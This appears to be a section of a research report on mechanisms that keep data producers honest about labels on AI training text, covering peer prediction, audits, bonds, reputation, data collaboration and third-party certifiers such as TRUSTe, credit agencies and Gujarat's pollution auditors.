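Suppose opinions average zero, and the developer asks editors to say "high" only when their opinion is above 0.1. An editor whose opinion is 0.11 should say "high". But opinions partly reflect chance, so this editor expects a colleague's opinion to be nearer the average, with only a 48% chance of being above 0.1. If editors are paid simply for agreeing, this editor does better by saying "low". If all editors near the cut-off do this, the effective cut-off rises to, say, 0.13, and editors just above it then have the same reason to say "low". The cut-off keeps rising until everyone says "low".

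Subtracting agreement on unrelated claims stops this slide but doesn't let the developer choose the cut-off between labels. Frongillo and colleagues find that in many cases only one cut-off is stable, and it depends on how people's opinions are related. In the example it is zero, the average opinion. If a developer defines "high" as "at least 95% of the medical claims are correct", the label might drift towards meaning "better than average". Frongillo and colleagues recommend asking for finer categories, such as low, medium and high, and letting the developer combine them afterwards, which makes more cut-offs stable.

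### Combining peer prediction with a few checks

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown argue that a developer who can check some claims should not use peer prediction for the rest. They compare such combinations with a simpler scheme that pays producers for agreeing with the checker on the claims it examines and pays a fixed amount for all the others. They find that the simpler scheme gives stronger guarantees with fewer checks than a large class of peer-prediction schemes.

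The two sites that copy press releases show why. Suppose the developer compares each site's answers with a perfect checker's on some claims and with its rival's on the rest. If one site brings back its editor while its rival still copies, its score rises from 0.21 to 0.34 on checked claims but falls from 0.48 to 0.17 on unchecked ones. Even if editors were free, the developer would have to check at least 71% of the claims for the site to gain by bringing its editor back.

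A fixed payment for unchecked claims removes the second effect. Careful work is then profitable at any audit rate, provided that the payment on checked claims is large enough to cover the cost of the editor. This holds whatever the rival does, so honesty is a dominant strategy.

This argument assumes that the checked claims are a fair sample, so that a site can't tell in advance which claims will never be checked. If nothing on a subject can be checked, a site can be careless there and careful everywhere else. Peer prediction is then one of the few tools left, and it works best where producers observe the same thing independently and have no easy source to copy. Measurements from separate clinics meet these conditions much better than articles about the same press release.

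For articles, the developer would usually do better to pay a fixed amount for unchecked labels and use disagreement between sites to choose which claims to check. It should still check some claims at random, because sites that all copied the same mistake will not disagree.

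## Asking producers to stake money or reputation on a label

With a bond, a producer deposits money in advance and forfeits it if its label proves false. The developer then doesn't have to collect a fine afterwards from a producer that may be unable or unwilling to pay. A bond can also help the developer judge a label before anyone checks the article, because the producers most willing to risk a deposit should be those that expect to get it back.

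### When a stake separates good producers from bad ones

In 1973, the economist Michael Spence used the example of job applicants to work out when such a signal can be trusted. A degree can show employers who is able, even if it teaches nothing useful, as long as able people find it easier to get. The higher wage is then worth the effort for them but not for the others. Expense alone isn't enough, because if a developer charged every site $90 to use a label worth $100, good and bad sites would both pay.

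A bond meets Spence's condition because unreliable producers lose it more often. Take the health site's five-part series, with a label premium of $100 per series. Suppose 2% of reliable series and 20% of unreliable ones contain a false claim, and that challengers expose half of those claims. A reliable producer then loses its bond on 1% of its series, and an unreliable one on 10%. To keep the sums simple, assume that a producer keeps the premium even when it loses the bond:

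| Bond | Reliable producer's average gain | Unreliable producer's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | $95 | $50 |
| $1,000 | $90 | $0 |
| $3,000 | $70 | −$200 |
| $10,000 | $0 | −$900 |
| $15,000 | −$50 | −$1,400 |

Any bond between $1,000 and $10,000 attracts only reliable producers, so the developer doesn't need to know in advance which producers are reliable. If a site first has to spend $60 on editing to make a series reliable, only $40 of the $100 premium is left to cover the risk of losing the bond, so the site will accept a bond of at most $4,000.

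A free sample can also signal quality, but unlike a bond, it gives away part of what the seller hopes to sell. According to *Signaling in Data Markets via Free Samples*, sellers who face little competition may do best by offering none, because a buyer who already has some samples needs to buy fewer, and poor samples may lose the seller the sale. With enough competitors, sellers do better by offering samples.

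### Wrongful challenges, tied-up money and rich producers

Now suppose that challengers sometimes win against a series that contains no false claim:

| Accurate series that wrongly lose the bond | Smallest bond that deters unreliable producers | Largest bond a reliable producer accepts | Largest bond if it must first spend $60 on editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1,000 | $10,000 | $4,000 |
| 1% | $926 | $5,051 | $2,020 |
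| 5% | $714 | $1,695 | $678 |

In the last row, wrongful challenges add four or five percentage points to both producers' risk. But the reliable producer's risk started at only 1%, so it rises almost sixfold. At that rate, no bond works for a site that has to pay an editor, because any bond small enough for the site to accept would also attract unreliable producers.

Tying up money has a similar effect. If a producer could earn 8% a year elsewhere and the bond stays locked up for a year, every $1,000 of bond costs $80 even if nobody challenges the label. Assuming no wrongful challenges, this cost shrinks the workable range from $1,000–$10,000 to about $560–$1,110. A site that has to pay for editing would accept no more than about $440, so again no bond works.

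Borrowing costs also differ between producers. A reliable blogger who borrows at 20% would refuse a bond above about $480, while an unreliable publisher who borrows at 4% would accept one of up to about $710. Spence's condition fails here because the bond costs the reliable producer more. Returning the money after 30 days instead of a year would fix this, raising the blogger's limit to about $3,800 and the publisher's to only about $970, but that assumes challengers find as many false claims in a month as in a year. Alternatively, the developer could keep the bond in an account that pays the producer interest.

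Being rich doesn't in itself make a bad label profitable. A billionaire who posts a $3,000 bond on an unreliable series still loses $300 on average to earn $100. The trouble starts when a false claim is worth far more to the producer than the label premium. Tunçer, in *Decentralized Curation*, considers an author who gains *V* if a false claim survives and loses the bond if it doesn't. If the chance of exposure is *q*, the author expects to lose money only if

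bond > *V* × (1 − *q*) / *q*

If half of false claims are exposed, the bond must be larger than *V*. A drug company that would gain $1 million from a false claim would need a bond of over $1 million, at least a hundred times what a reliable producer of ordinary articles could accept. The required bond rises steeply as fewer false claims are exposed. Tunçer calculates that it must be about 20 times *V* if challengers find only 5% of false claims and juries decide correctly 94% of the time.

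A reader raised a similar objection to *News Accuracy Bonds*, in which the economist Robin Hanson proposed bonds for news articles. The reader argued that planting a trusted story just before a presidential election might be worth $50 million to a candidate, while a real news organisation might not survive a single payout that large. The reader also doubted that anyone would insure publishers, because a journalist could deliberately publish a falsehood after having a friend bet against the insurer's shares.

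### Who judges a dispute and who pays for it

Under Hanson's proposal, publishers could offer a bond to anyone who shows that an article is false. Readers would see the size of the bond from a standard icon. Independent organisations would judge disputes, and each bond would list the judges it accepts. The challenger would pay for the judging in advance and get back double the cost if the judges agreed that the article was false. To limit their risk, publishers could buy insurance or cap the number of bonds they pay on each day's news. However, a publisher that had reached its cap would lose no more bond money for further false articles that day.

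Van Alstyne (2020), in *Proposal*, designed a "market for truth" for political advertisements on social media. An advertiser would place a pledge of money in escrow with a third party. A challenger would pay a non-refundable fee to cover an independent fact-check, and would receive the pledge if the advertisement proved false. If nobody challenged the advertisement within, say, 30 days, the advertiser would get the pledge back. Van Alstyne suggests fact-checking organisations such as PolitiFact as judges, or a random panel of Fox and CNN viewers, but not the platform or the government. One body would define what counts as a false advertisement, and another would judge individual cases. A developer could likewise hold producers' pledges but leave the verdicts to someone else.

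Other designs require more of challengers. *A New Incentive Model For Content Trust* (Barbosa, Kirshner and colleagues, 2025) would require a challenger to stake as much as the producer did. A jury would decide the dispute, and the winner and the jurors would share the loser's stake. Tunçer would require the challenger to stake at least a quarter of the bond and to pay a judging fee and a tax that it never recovers.

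These rules determine how sure a challenger has to be. The table assumes a $2,000 bond and judging costs of $300. It leaves out Tunçer's tax and assumes that a winning challenger gets 80% of the stake in Barbosa and colleagues' scheme:

| Scheme | Challenger gains by winning | Challenger loses by losing | Chance of winning needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | $2,300 | $300 | 12% |
| Van Alstyne | $1,700 | $300 | 15% |
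| Tunçer | $1,700 | $800 | 32% |
| Barbosa and colleagues | $1,600 | $2,000 | 56% |

If challengers lose little money when they are wrong, more people will gamble on weak challenges, which does the most damage when the judges make many mistakes. A large penalty protects honest producers, but it also protects false claims that are hard to disprove. If the judges are accurate, a developer should probably start with a penalty near the low end, because few people will report a doubtful dose if they could lose $2,000 for being wrong.

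As the blogger's case shows, even a careful and honest producer can have good reason to refuse a pledge, because it ties up money and may be challenged wrongfully. Van Alstyne is therefore too harsh on small producers when he argues that an advertiser who refuses to make a pledge is probably lying, since a pledge costs honest advertisers nothing. Barbosa and colleagues allow for honest refusals, noting that a missing bond may mean only that the author can't yet prove the claim.

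#### Which errors should count

Hanson cites a 2007 study that found some kind of error in just over 59% of US newspaper articles. If any error could cost a publisher its bond and challengers found half of the faulty articles, a typical publisher would lose the bond on about 30% of its articles. A $100 premium would then support a bond of only about $340. Hanson therefore suggests that bonds mainly pay out on articles that are wrong overall or misleading about their core claims. Judges could also vary the payment, so that an invented quotation costs more than a slightly altered one. Van Alstyne would refund half of the pledge for a half-truth.

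The simplest version for a developer is probably to pick a few specific claims from each article and ask the producer to post a bond on them. The producer then loses no money over a spelling mistake, and the judges don't have to decide whether the whole article is misleading.

#### Why challengers may stop looking

Challengers have to find a false claim before they can win anything, and Tunçer points out that searching is profitable only if false claims are common enough. Suppose it costs $40 to examine a series, a challenger finds half of the false claims, and each successful challenge earns $1,700. If 20% of unreliable series contain a false claim, examining one earns an average of 0.2 × 0.5 × $1,700 = $170. Examining a reliable series earns an average of only $17, which is less than the $40 cost.

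If the bond attracts only reliable producers, challengers lose money looking for false claims, so they stop. Unreliable producers can then post bonds safely until false claims become common enough for challengers to return. The developer's own audits had the same problem. A bond above $4,300 would keep challengers searching even among reliable series, but a site that has to pay for editing would accept a bond of at most $4,000.

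This problem is worse for training data, because fewer people may see the data. Anyone can challenge a public news story, but perhaps only the developer can read an archive it has licensed privately. The developer would then have to pay for random checks itself, though the bond would still guarantee that it can collect the penalty.

### A marketplace experiment

Later work calls bonds like Van Alstyne's "truth warrants". *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025) tests them in an online game with 250 US participants, who all played buyers. Half shopped in a market with seller ratings, and the other half in one with both ratings and warrants. The game lasted up to seven rounds. In each round, seven computer-controlled sellers offered one product each, and a participant could buy up to three. Every seller advertised high quality, but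 some delivered low quality. Sellers could drop a bad rating at no cost by changing their brand name.

A seller that added a warrant could charge 12 instead of 10, but put 8 at stake. A cheated buyer could pay a small fee to claim that money, and a judge who never erred decided the case. The profit on a sale was:

| Seller's choice | Profit |
|---|---|
| High quality, no warrant | 4 |
| High quality, with a warrant | 6 |
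| Low quality sold as high, no warrant | 8 |
| Low quality sold as high, with a warrant, after a challenge | 2 |

Buyers valued the warrants, which helped the sellers that used them, partly at the expense of those that didn't. The paper's statistical model implies that a product from a seller with a neutral rating sold about 0.37 units a round in the ordinary market. In the market with warrants, a product sold 0.49 units with a warrant and 0.19 without one. Warranted products also made their first sale about two rounds earlier than products in the ordinary market.

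Total sales were 11.4% lower than in the ordinary market and buyers were worse off, mainly because warranted products cost more while buyers' budgets stayed the same. Some buyers also lost their fee by challenging true claims in the hope of winning the stake. The volume of false claims fell, but according to the April 2025 draft, this result still needed statistical testing.

For training data, the experiment suggests that a buyer will pay more for a label backed by money. It provides very little evidence about whether bonds make producers honest, since the sellers were programs following fixed strategies. Lying without a warrant was the most profitable choice as long as someone bought the product, so a developer should pay the premium only for labels that come with a bond.

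### Three studies of news headlines

In *Truth warrants*, Nichols (2025) tested how people behave when their own money is at stake. In the first study, 1,490 social media users each saw 20 news headlines, half of them true, and decided which to share. Each participant started with 50 cents, gained 5 cents for sharing a headline that Nichols had classed as interesting, and lost 5 cents for sharing one classed as boring. These payments mimicked platforms that reward attention instead of accuracy.

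One group could only choose whether to share a headline. A second group could also endorse it as true for free. A third could endorse it, gaining 10 cents if the headline was true and losing 10 cents if it was false.

| Group | True headlines shared for each false one |
|---|---|
| No endorsement | 0.78 |
| Free endorsement | 1.00 |
| Endorsement with 10 cents at stake | 1.64 |

Free endorsements led people to share more true headlines but had no detectable effect on their sharing of false ones. When endorsing put money at stake, the percentage of false headlines that people shared was about eight points lower than in the group that couldn't endorse anything. People in the money-at-stake group were also less likely than those with free endorsements to share interesting but false headlines without endorsing them, even though doing so would have earned them 5 cents. Having to consider whether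 some headlines were true may have made them more careful about the rest.

This comparison is the best evidence here that a stake adds something to a bare statement. But participants judged other people's headlines, while a health site knows how it produced its own articles. Nichols also rewarded correct endorsements, whereas a bond only returns the producer's money, so the test resembles a bond combined with a label premium. Fact-checkers had already settled the claims, so participants automatically lost money on every false endorsement. Nichols leaves open who would judge disputes in a real system.

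In the second study, 2,003 people rated the accuracy of headlines from 1 to 7. An endorsement with money behind it raised the average rating of true headlines from 5.05 to 5.41, but it also raised the average for false headlines from about 2.1 to 2.4. This resembles the weakness of the language models that learned false definitions more readily when those definitions carried a trusted tag. A bond makes a label more believable, so a false label that goes undetected can do more harm.

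The third study, with 1,784 people, combined the two tasks. Participants first shared headlines themselves, then rated headlines that others had endorsed. This time, endorsements made true headlines more believable but not false ones. Experience with the system may have helped, but developers can't assume a model will learn the same judgement.

This study also included people who received no payment for sharing. They shared 1.31 true headlines for each false one, compared with 0.70 among people paid only for interesting headlines and 1.48 among those who could also stake money. Staking offset the payment's effect on this ratio, but people who could stake money still shared more false headlines than the unpaid group because they shared more headlines overall.

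### Truth Post

Truth Post, a website launched in 2023, let authors publish articles backed by a bond of real money. Anyone could challenge an article, and Kleros, an online dispute service that uses paid jurors, would decide who got the money.

Hardly anyone used the site. Tunçer reports that by April 9, 2026, its public record showed only 16 transactions from outside. Authors had published five articles and raised three bonds, and most of the other transactions were withdrawals. Nobody had challenged an article. Tunçer calls the launch unsuccessful and doesn't claim to know why. One possible reason is that the first version lacked many planned features, such as reward budgets and a full reputation system.

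The site shows that someone can build such a system, but five unchallenged articles can't show whether bonds improve accuracy or whether a developer's scheme would fail. Tunçer doesn't describe any buyer who paid extra for bonded articles, whereas a developer would offer a premium. Hanson suggests that news bonds may never have caught on because most readers don't care much about accuracy. A developer whose model gives wrong medical answers has a stronger reason to care.

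The lack of challenges is more worrying. A developer shouldn't count on volunteers to check labels, especially in the first years, when few people know they can win money.

### Reputation as a stake

A producer that hopes to sell again also has its future income at stake. Suppose the health site earns a $100 premium on each series and spends $60 on editing, so it makes $40 per series by being honest. Skipping the editing once saves it $60, but if the developer finds out, the site never earns a premium from that developer again.

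How much that threat matters depends on the discount factor, *δ*, which is the value today of a dollar that the site expects from its next sale. It allows for interest and for the chance that the business relationship ends first. All the future premiums, after editing costs, are worth

$40 × (*δ* + *δ*² + *δ*³ + …) = $40 × *δ* / (1 − *δ*)

If the developer discovers the lie with probability *q*, and there are no false alarms, honesty pays when

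*q* × $40 × *δ* / (1 − *δ*) ≥ $60

| Chance that the developer discovers the lie | Smallest discount factor that keeps the site honest |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.75 |
| 10% | 0.94 |

Suppose the site sells one series a month, interest is 10% a year, and there is a 5% chance each month that the contract ends for some other reason. The discount factor is about 0.943, so the site stays honest even if the developer discovers only one lie in ten. If it sells one series a year under the same conditions, the factor is about 0.49, and the site profits from skipping the editing even if the developer always finds out. Reputation therefore works much better for a continuing supply of news than for the one-off sale of an archive.

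A single lie can also pay more than the site would lose by being caught. With monthly sales, the site's future premiums are worth about $660 after editing costs, so the threat of losing them won't stop it from exaggerating a trial result if a drug company offers it $10,000. A publisher that sells 200 series a month has about $131,000 to lose if the developer would drop the whole publisher over one lie. Under that policy, however, a false alarm could cost an honest publisher just as much.

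Tunçer proposes a reputation score that works like a bond, rising a little with each article that survives and falling sharply when a challenge succeeds. In a simulation, the typical honest author had a score of 8.8 after 120 rounds, compared with 0.2 for the typical dishonest one. None of the simulation's settings came from real use, so the result mainly shows that the formula can separate honest from dishonest authors if enough lies are exposed.

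Like exclusion, reputation does little to deter a producer that can return under a new name, as sellers in the marketplace experiment could. A new producer, however careful, also has no reputation to stake. A bond works from the first sale, so a developer could ask for a large one at the start and reduce it as the producer gains more future business to lose. The developer should still keep a minimum bond, since some producers may build a good record only to abuse it later.

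### When contributors need one another's data

Sometimes a producer stands to lose access to the finished model. Hospitals, for example, may face legal restrictions on selling patient records, as *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms* (2026) notes, but still want a model trained on everyone's data.

Asking contributors how good their data are can fail badly. *Unravelling in Collaborative Learning* (2024) studies a platform that applies the rules that would be best if every answer were true. In any equilibrium where contributors don't randomise, either nobody takes part or only the owner of the worst data does. If the platform can use payments, it can restore honesty by charging each contributor for the effect of its report on the others. Without payments, it can test a few samples from each contributor, which makes full participation an equilibrium with high probability.

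Alaei, Daei Naby and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Data Collaboration*, look for the best rules when each contributor knows the quality of its own data and the platform doesn't. The platform wants accurate results and also revenue. They prove that the best truthful scheme works like this:

1. Each contributor reports the quality of its data.
2. The platform sets a separate quality threshold for each contributor.
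3. A contributor whose reported quality is above its threshold receives the shared result. One below it doesn't.
4. Those that receive the result pay a price based on how relevant the others' data are to the task.

A simple example helps to show why needing the result can encourage honesty. Suppose a clinic and a group of others have each measured the same average. The expected squared error is 4 for the clinic's figure and 1 for the group's. The platform gives more weight to whichever figure it believes is more precise:

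| Error the clinic reports | Weight on the clinic's figure | Actual error of the shared result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (true) | 20% | 0.80 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.25 |
| 0.25 | 80% | 2.60 |

If the clinic exaggerates its quality, the platform relies too much on the clinic's poor data and gives the clinic a worse result. A news site that sells articles and never uses the model isn't harmed this way. The example assumes the clinic has to use the result as it stands. A clinic that knew the weights could subtract its own figure and recover the group's, so wanting a good result isn't always enough to keep it honest.

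Alaei and colleagues also let contributors spend money to improve their data before joining. Each contributor then has a reason to make more effort when the others do, because better data make the shared result more valuable. This reduces free-riding, in which a contributor does little and relies on everyone else's work.

But even mutual need can't make honesty a producer's best choice regardless of what the others do. Clinton et al. (2025), in *Collaborative Mean Estimation Among Heterogeneous Strategic Agents*, prove that no useful scheme can guarantee this in a related problem, where contributors with different costs pool data to estimate averages.

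The threshold-and-price scheme would suit a group of hospitals or medical publishers building a model for their own use. It is much less effective when a developer sells model access to anyone, because a health site that the developer excludes can still buy a subscription.

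## Using outside certifiers and keeping them honest

A small health site may have no money for a bond and no reputation to lose. It could instead ask a certifier, a third party that the developer already trusts, to vouch for it. A certifier can collect what the site's staff already know, for example by asking for the editor's notes. It can also discover things nobody knew, by comparing articles with the trials themselves. Developers can save money by sharing a certifier. If inspecting the site costs $5,000 and ten developers rely on the result, each needs to pay only $500.

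But a certifier that earns its fees by approving sites may profit from a false label as much as the site does, so the developer has to worry about both.

Suppose 60 of 100 health sites are careful and 40 are careless. The value of a certificate depends on which sites get one:

| Who gets a certificate | Careful sites with one | Careless sites with one | Share of certified sites that are careful |
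|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the careful sites, a tenth of the careless | 30 | 4 | 88% |
| Half of each | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| 30% of the careful sites, 60% of the careless | 18 | 24 | 43% |

*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) shows that a certificate is good news about a site only if careful sites are more likely to get one than careless sites. If careless sites are more likely to get one, the certificate is a warning. That can happen when approval is easy, because a respected site doesn't need a certificate and a dubious one does.

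### Why a certifier may reveal very little

Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, studied certifiers that examine sellers and then choose what to tell buyers. In a range of settings, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above a minimum standard. It can still keep a large share of the gains from trade.

An example in the style of *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification* (Pollrich and Strausz, 2023) shows why. Article archives come in three equally common kinds, worth $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000 to a developer. Only the owners know which kind they have. The developer pays what it expects an archive to be worth, and assumes an archive without a certificate is the worst kind.

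1. Suppose the certifier reveals each archive's exact value and charges everyone the same fee. The owner of a middling archive will pay up to $10,000 for this, and the owner of the best kind up to $20,000. A $10,000 fee attracts two owners in three and a $20,000 fee attracts one in three, so the certifier averages about $6,667 per archive either way.
2. Suppose it gives every archive the same certificate. The developer then pays $20,000 for any certified archive, the average value. Every owner will pay up to $10,000 to avoid looking like the worst kind, so the certifier can earn $10,000 per archive.

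The certifier earns more by telling the developer nothing.

The certifier could also earn $10,000 on average while revealing everything, by charging nothing for the lowest certificate, $10,000 for the middle one and $20,000 for the highest. But then it would profit from overrating archives. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators proposed flat fees to remove that incentive from credit ratings, but Pollrich and Strausz prove that a flat fee leads a profit-maximising certifier to reveal less.

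In their model, the lost information harms nobody, because quality is fixed and every good still sells. A developer would be worse off without that information, because it wants to give better text more weight. The health site would also have no reason to spend $12 on an editor if its certificate would look the same with or without one. In *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, Albano and Lizzeri (2001) let sellers choose their quality and find that a certifier raises it, but by less than full information would.

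Letting producers choose the test doesn't help. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) find in *Test Design and Minimum Standards* that simple pass/fail tests are then likely to dominate the market.

All these results depend on someone other than the buyer choosing what the certifier reveals. A developer can avoid the problem by paying the certifier a flat fee and requiring it by contract to report, say, the error rate it found at each site.

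### How producers shop for a good rating

Before the financial crisis, companies that issued bonds and more complicated investments paid agencies to rate them, and typically paid only for ratings they chose to publish. In 2007, an analyst at one agency wrote that an investment "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models what goes wrong under this arrangement.

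An agency earns its fee only for a favourable rating, because no issuer buys a bad one. It loses future profit from an inflated rating only if the investment fails and investors realise that it lied. It therefore inflates the rating if the fee is larger than the profit it expects to lose. Say a certifier charges the health site $5,000 for a certificate, and would lose $40,000 in future profits if a developer caught it approving a careless site. If the chance of being caught is 10%, the certifier expects to lose $4,000, so a false approval gains it $1,000 on average. Bolton and colleagues find that agencies are more tempted to inflate ratings for important clients, and in boom times, when more buyers trust ratings without question.

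Producers can also exploit honest certifiers by trying several and hiding the rejections. Suppose each certifier judges a site correctly 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent. With the same 60 careful and 40 careless sites:

| Certifiers each site tries | Careful sites with at least one approval | Careless sites with at least one approval | Share of approved sites that are careful |
|---|---|---|---|
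| 1 | 80% | 20% | 86% |
| 2 | 96% | 36% | 80% |
| 5 | nearly 100% | 67% | 69% |

In Bolton and colleagues' model, two truthful agencies can serve the market worse than one, because an issuer has more chances to find a good rating, but they still serve it better than a single agency that inflates. Some evidence fits the model. Corporate bond ratings became less accurate as Fitch, the third agency, competed harder with the two leaders.

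Lizzeri, however, finds that competition among certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. He assumes that certifiers commit in advance to what they will disclose. In the rating-agency model, the agencies can't do this, issuers suppress the ratings they dislike, and some investors don't allow for the suppression. A developer is in the same position as those investors if its software gives certified text extra weight without checking how many certifiers turned the site down, even if the developer thinks of itself as a sophisticated buyer.

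Bolton and colleagues suggest three remedies that work together. Issuers should pay before they learn the rating, which removes the agency's reason to inflate it. New York's attorney general reached an agreement of this kind with the three main rating agencies in 2008. Agencies should also have to publish every rating, because an issuer who has paid can still hide a bad one. Someone should also inspect the agencies' methods, since an agency that already has its money gains little from careful work.

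Stahl and Strausz (2017) identify two drawbacks to having the buyer, in this case the developer, hire the certifier. First, the buyer learns nothing from a missing certificate, whereas a seller who could have sought certification but didn't probably has something to hide. Second, a certifier paid by buyers may have a reason to keep the market opaque. The developer can make up for the first drawback by inspecting every producer that claims a premium.

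### Privacy seals on websites

TRUSTe, founded in the 1990s, sold seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors about privacy. Edelman checked whether sites with the seal were more trustworthy than sites without it. He used a list of about half a million popular sites from a large US internet provider. The company SiteAdvisor had tested these sites automatically. For example, it entered a new email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages that arrived, and it installed downloads on separate virtual computers to look for spyware.

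Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) failed these tests, compared with 2.5% of the other sites. Sites with the seal were still more likely to fail after Edelman controlled for popularity and type, and also when the comparison covered only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail.

BBBOnline, a rival run by the Better Business Bureau, did better. Only three of its 287 sites (about 1%) failed, but the numbers are so small that the difference from other sites could be chance. BBBOnline required applicants to belong to a local branch of the bureau and to have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, while TRUSTe relied mostly on what applicants said about themselves. Both charged the sites they certified, up to about $7,000 or $8,000 a year, so taking money from the sites it certifies doesn't always make a certifier careless. But BBBOnline's strictness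 kept it small. It had a backlog of applicants, reported only 631 certificates in all, and eventually stopped accepting new applicants for the privacy seal.

TRUSTe's members also seem to have become worse over time. None of its 28 members in January 1998 failed the tests, compared with 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. The 3.4% figure is lower than 5.4% because it covers the whole membership list. The trend is approximate because Edelman had no old test results and judged past members by their later behaviour. One simple explanation is that respectable founding members gave the seal a good name and dubious sites then paid to share it.

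TRUSTe (2006) replied that it turned down 12% of applicants on average and required every certified site to make changes. It also objected that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy. It said that two of the four bad sites Edelman had named were no longer members and that a third was on the member list by mistake. A second post, TRUSTe's *We Don't Do SiteAdvisor* (2006), said that its certifications and SiteAdvisor's ratings were not comparable. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman answered that one of the former members had held TRUSTe's seal for at least 13 months while sending users hundreds of emails a week. Edelman also disclosed serving on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

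TRUSTe had a point, because a site can follow its privacy policy and still flood people with email. But visitors took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. Developers could make the same mistake with a certificate for good editorial procedures, because a site can follow those procedures and still publish false claims.

A later FTC case supported the criticism of TRUSTe's diligence. In 2014 the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that between 2006 and January 2013 TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it promised. TRUSTe settled without admitting wrongdoing and paid $200,000, less than $200 per missed review. The FTC (2015) made the order final the following March. A penalty that small, imposed years later, is a weak deterrent for a certifier that charges thousands of dollars a year.

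Unreliable certifiers can also hurt honest producers. In an online experiment with 757 people, *Why so skeptical?* (Lins, Greulich and colleagues, 2024) found that doubts about a seal or the organisation behind it made people mistrust the website that displayed it.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to keep certifiers honest comes from India. In the state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential for pollution must submit yearly audits. The factories had always chosen and paid their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system on 473 factories over two years. A random half kept the old system. For the other half, four things changed:

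- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) per factory. Under the old system, factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average, which was less than honest measurement usually cost.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per factory and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

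To measure honesty under the old system, the researchers also sent engineers to some of the factories that still used it, without telling the auditors. For one air pollutant, soot and other fine particles, the results were:

| Factories under the old system | Auditors' reports | Engineers' readings |
|---|---|---|
| Over the legal limit | 7% | 59% |
| Just under the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 19% |

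Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution under the new one, so the change came mostly from the rules and not from hiring more honest people.

The factories responded by polluting less. Average emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between readings, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories. This is encouraging for a developer that wants better articles as well as honest labels. But the factories had a strong reason to care what auditors reported, because the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of them in the year before the experiment.

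The experiment introduced all four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Higher pay alone wouldn't stop a factory from bribing its auditor, and repeat readings would achieve less if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to get hired. Some evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped in the second year, but it doesn't come from the random assignment. According to 3ie, a funder of impact evaluations, the regulator began changing its rules in response to the findings.

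A pollution reading is easier to check twice than an article. Two engineers with the same equipment should get similar results, while the specialists in *NewsBench* often disagreed about the same claim. The method should work best for labels with a clear answer, such as whether an editor's notes exist or whether a quoted passage appears in the trial.

### Certifiers of news producers

The Journalism Trust Initiative, which the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders started, already certifies how newsrooms operate. Its standard includes whether an outlet discloses its owners and income, corrects its mistakes and deals with complaints. An outlet first assesses itself, then hires an outside auditor to check its answers. The auditor doesn't judge whether the articles are true. Because the outlet hires the auditor, the arrangement is closer to Gujarat's old system than to its new one.

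NewsGuard rates whole news sites, partly on their content. It uses nine criteria, and the one with the most weight, worth 22 of the 100 points, is not repeatedly publishing false or seriously misleading content. Its customers include advertisers and technology companies. The sites don't pay for their ratings, so NewsGuard loses no fee when it gives a bad one. Critics accuse it of political bias, and in 2024 Brendan Carr of the US Federal Communications Commission described it as part of a "censorship cartel". NewsGuard says it applies the same criteria to every site, whatever the site's politics.

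In 2023, Hause Lin and other researchers compared six sets of expert ratings of news sites and found that they generally correlated highly. A site's score is therefore less likely to depend on one rater's whims, although raters who share a blind spot would also agree.

Microsoft has licensed NewsGuard's ratings and worked with Reporters Without Borders to use the Journalism Trust Initiative in Bing. But no developer is publicly known to use either certifier to decide what it pays for training text. Because both judge whole outlets, they would be most useful for deciding which producers to admit to a labelling scheme.

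### Appointing and checking a certifier

A developer could combine these findings as follows. The example again uses a site with 200 article series, a $100 premium, a 5% audit rate and audits that cost $50.

1. Write down exactly what the certificate covers. "We compared ten series with the trials they cite and found two false labels" is much harder to misread than "trusted publisher". The dispute over TRUSTe supports this step, though nobody has tested such wording on developers.
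2. Choose the certifier for each site at random from an approved list, and change it regularly. Random assignment was part of the successful package in Gujarat.
3. Pay a flat fee from a common fund before the work starts, and make sure the fee covers honest work. Ten audits cost $500 and rechecking two of them costs $100, so the whole bill is $3 a series. Producers can contribute to the fund as long as they don't control who gets the money. The Gujarat experiment and the ratings model both support this.
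4. Publish every result, including failures and applications that a site withdrew. This should end ratings shopping in theory, but the evidence is a model and not a trial.
5. Have a separate team recheck a random 20% of the certifier's work without warning. Gujarat used the same share, and the engineers came from institutions that didn't compete for the auditors' business. With 100 such sites, the team would recheck 200 series, enough to estimate a 10% rate of disagreement to within about four percentage points.
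6. Pay certifiers more for accuracy, and count wrongful rejections as well as wrongful approvals. Otherwise a certifier can protect itself by rejecting everything doubtful. The evidence for accuracy pay is suggestive, and the Gujarat auditors' usual fault was leniency.
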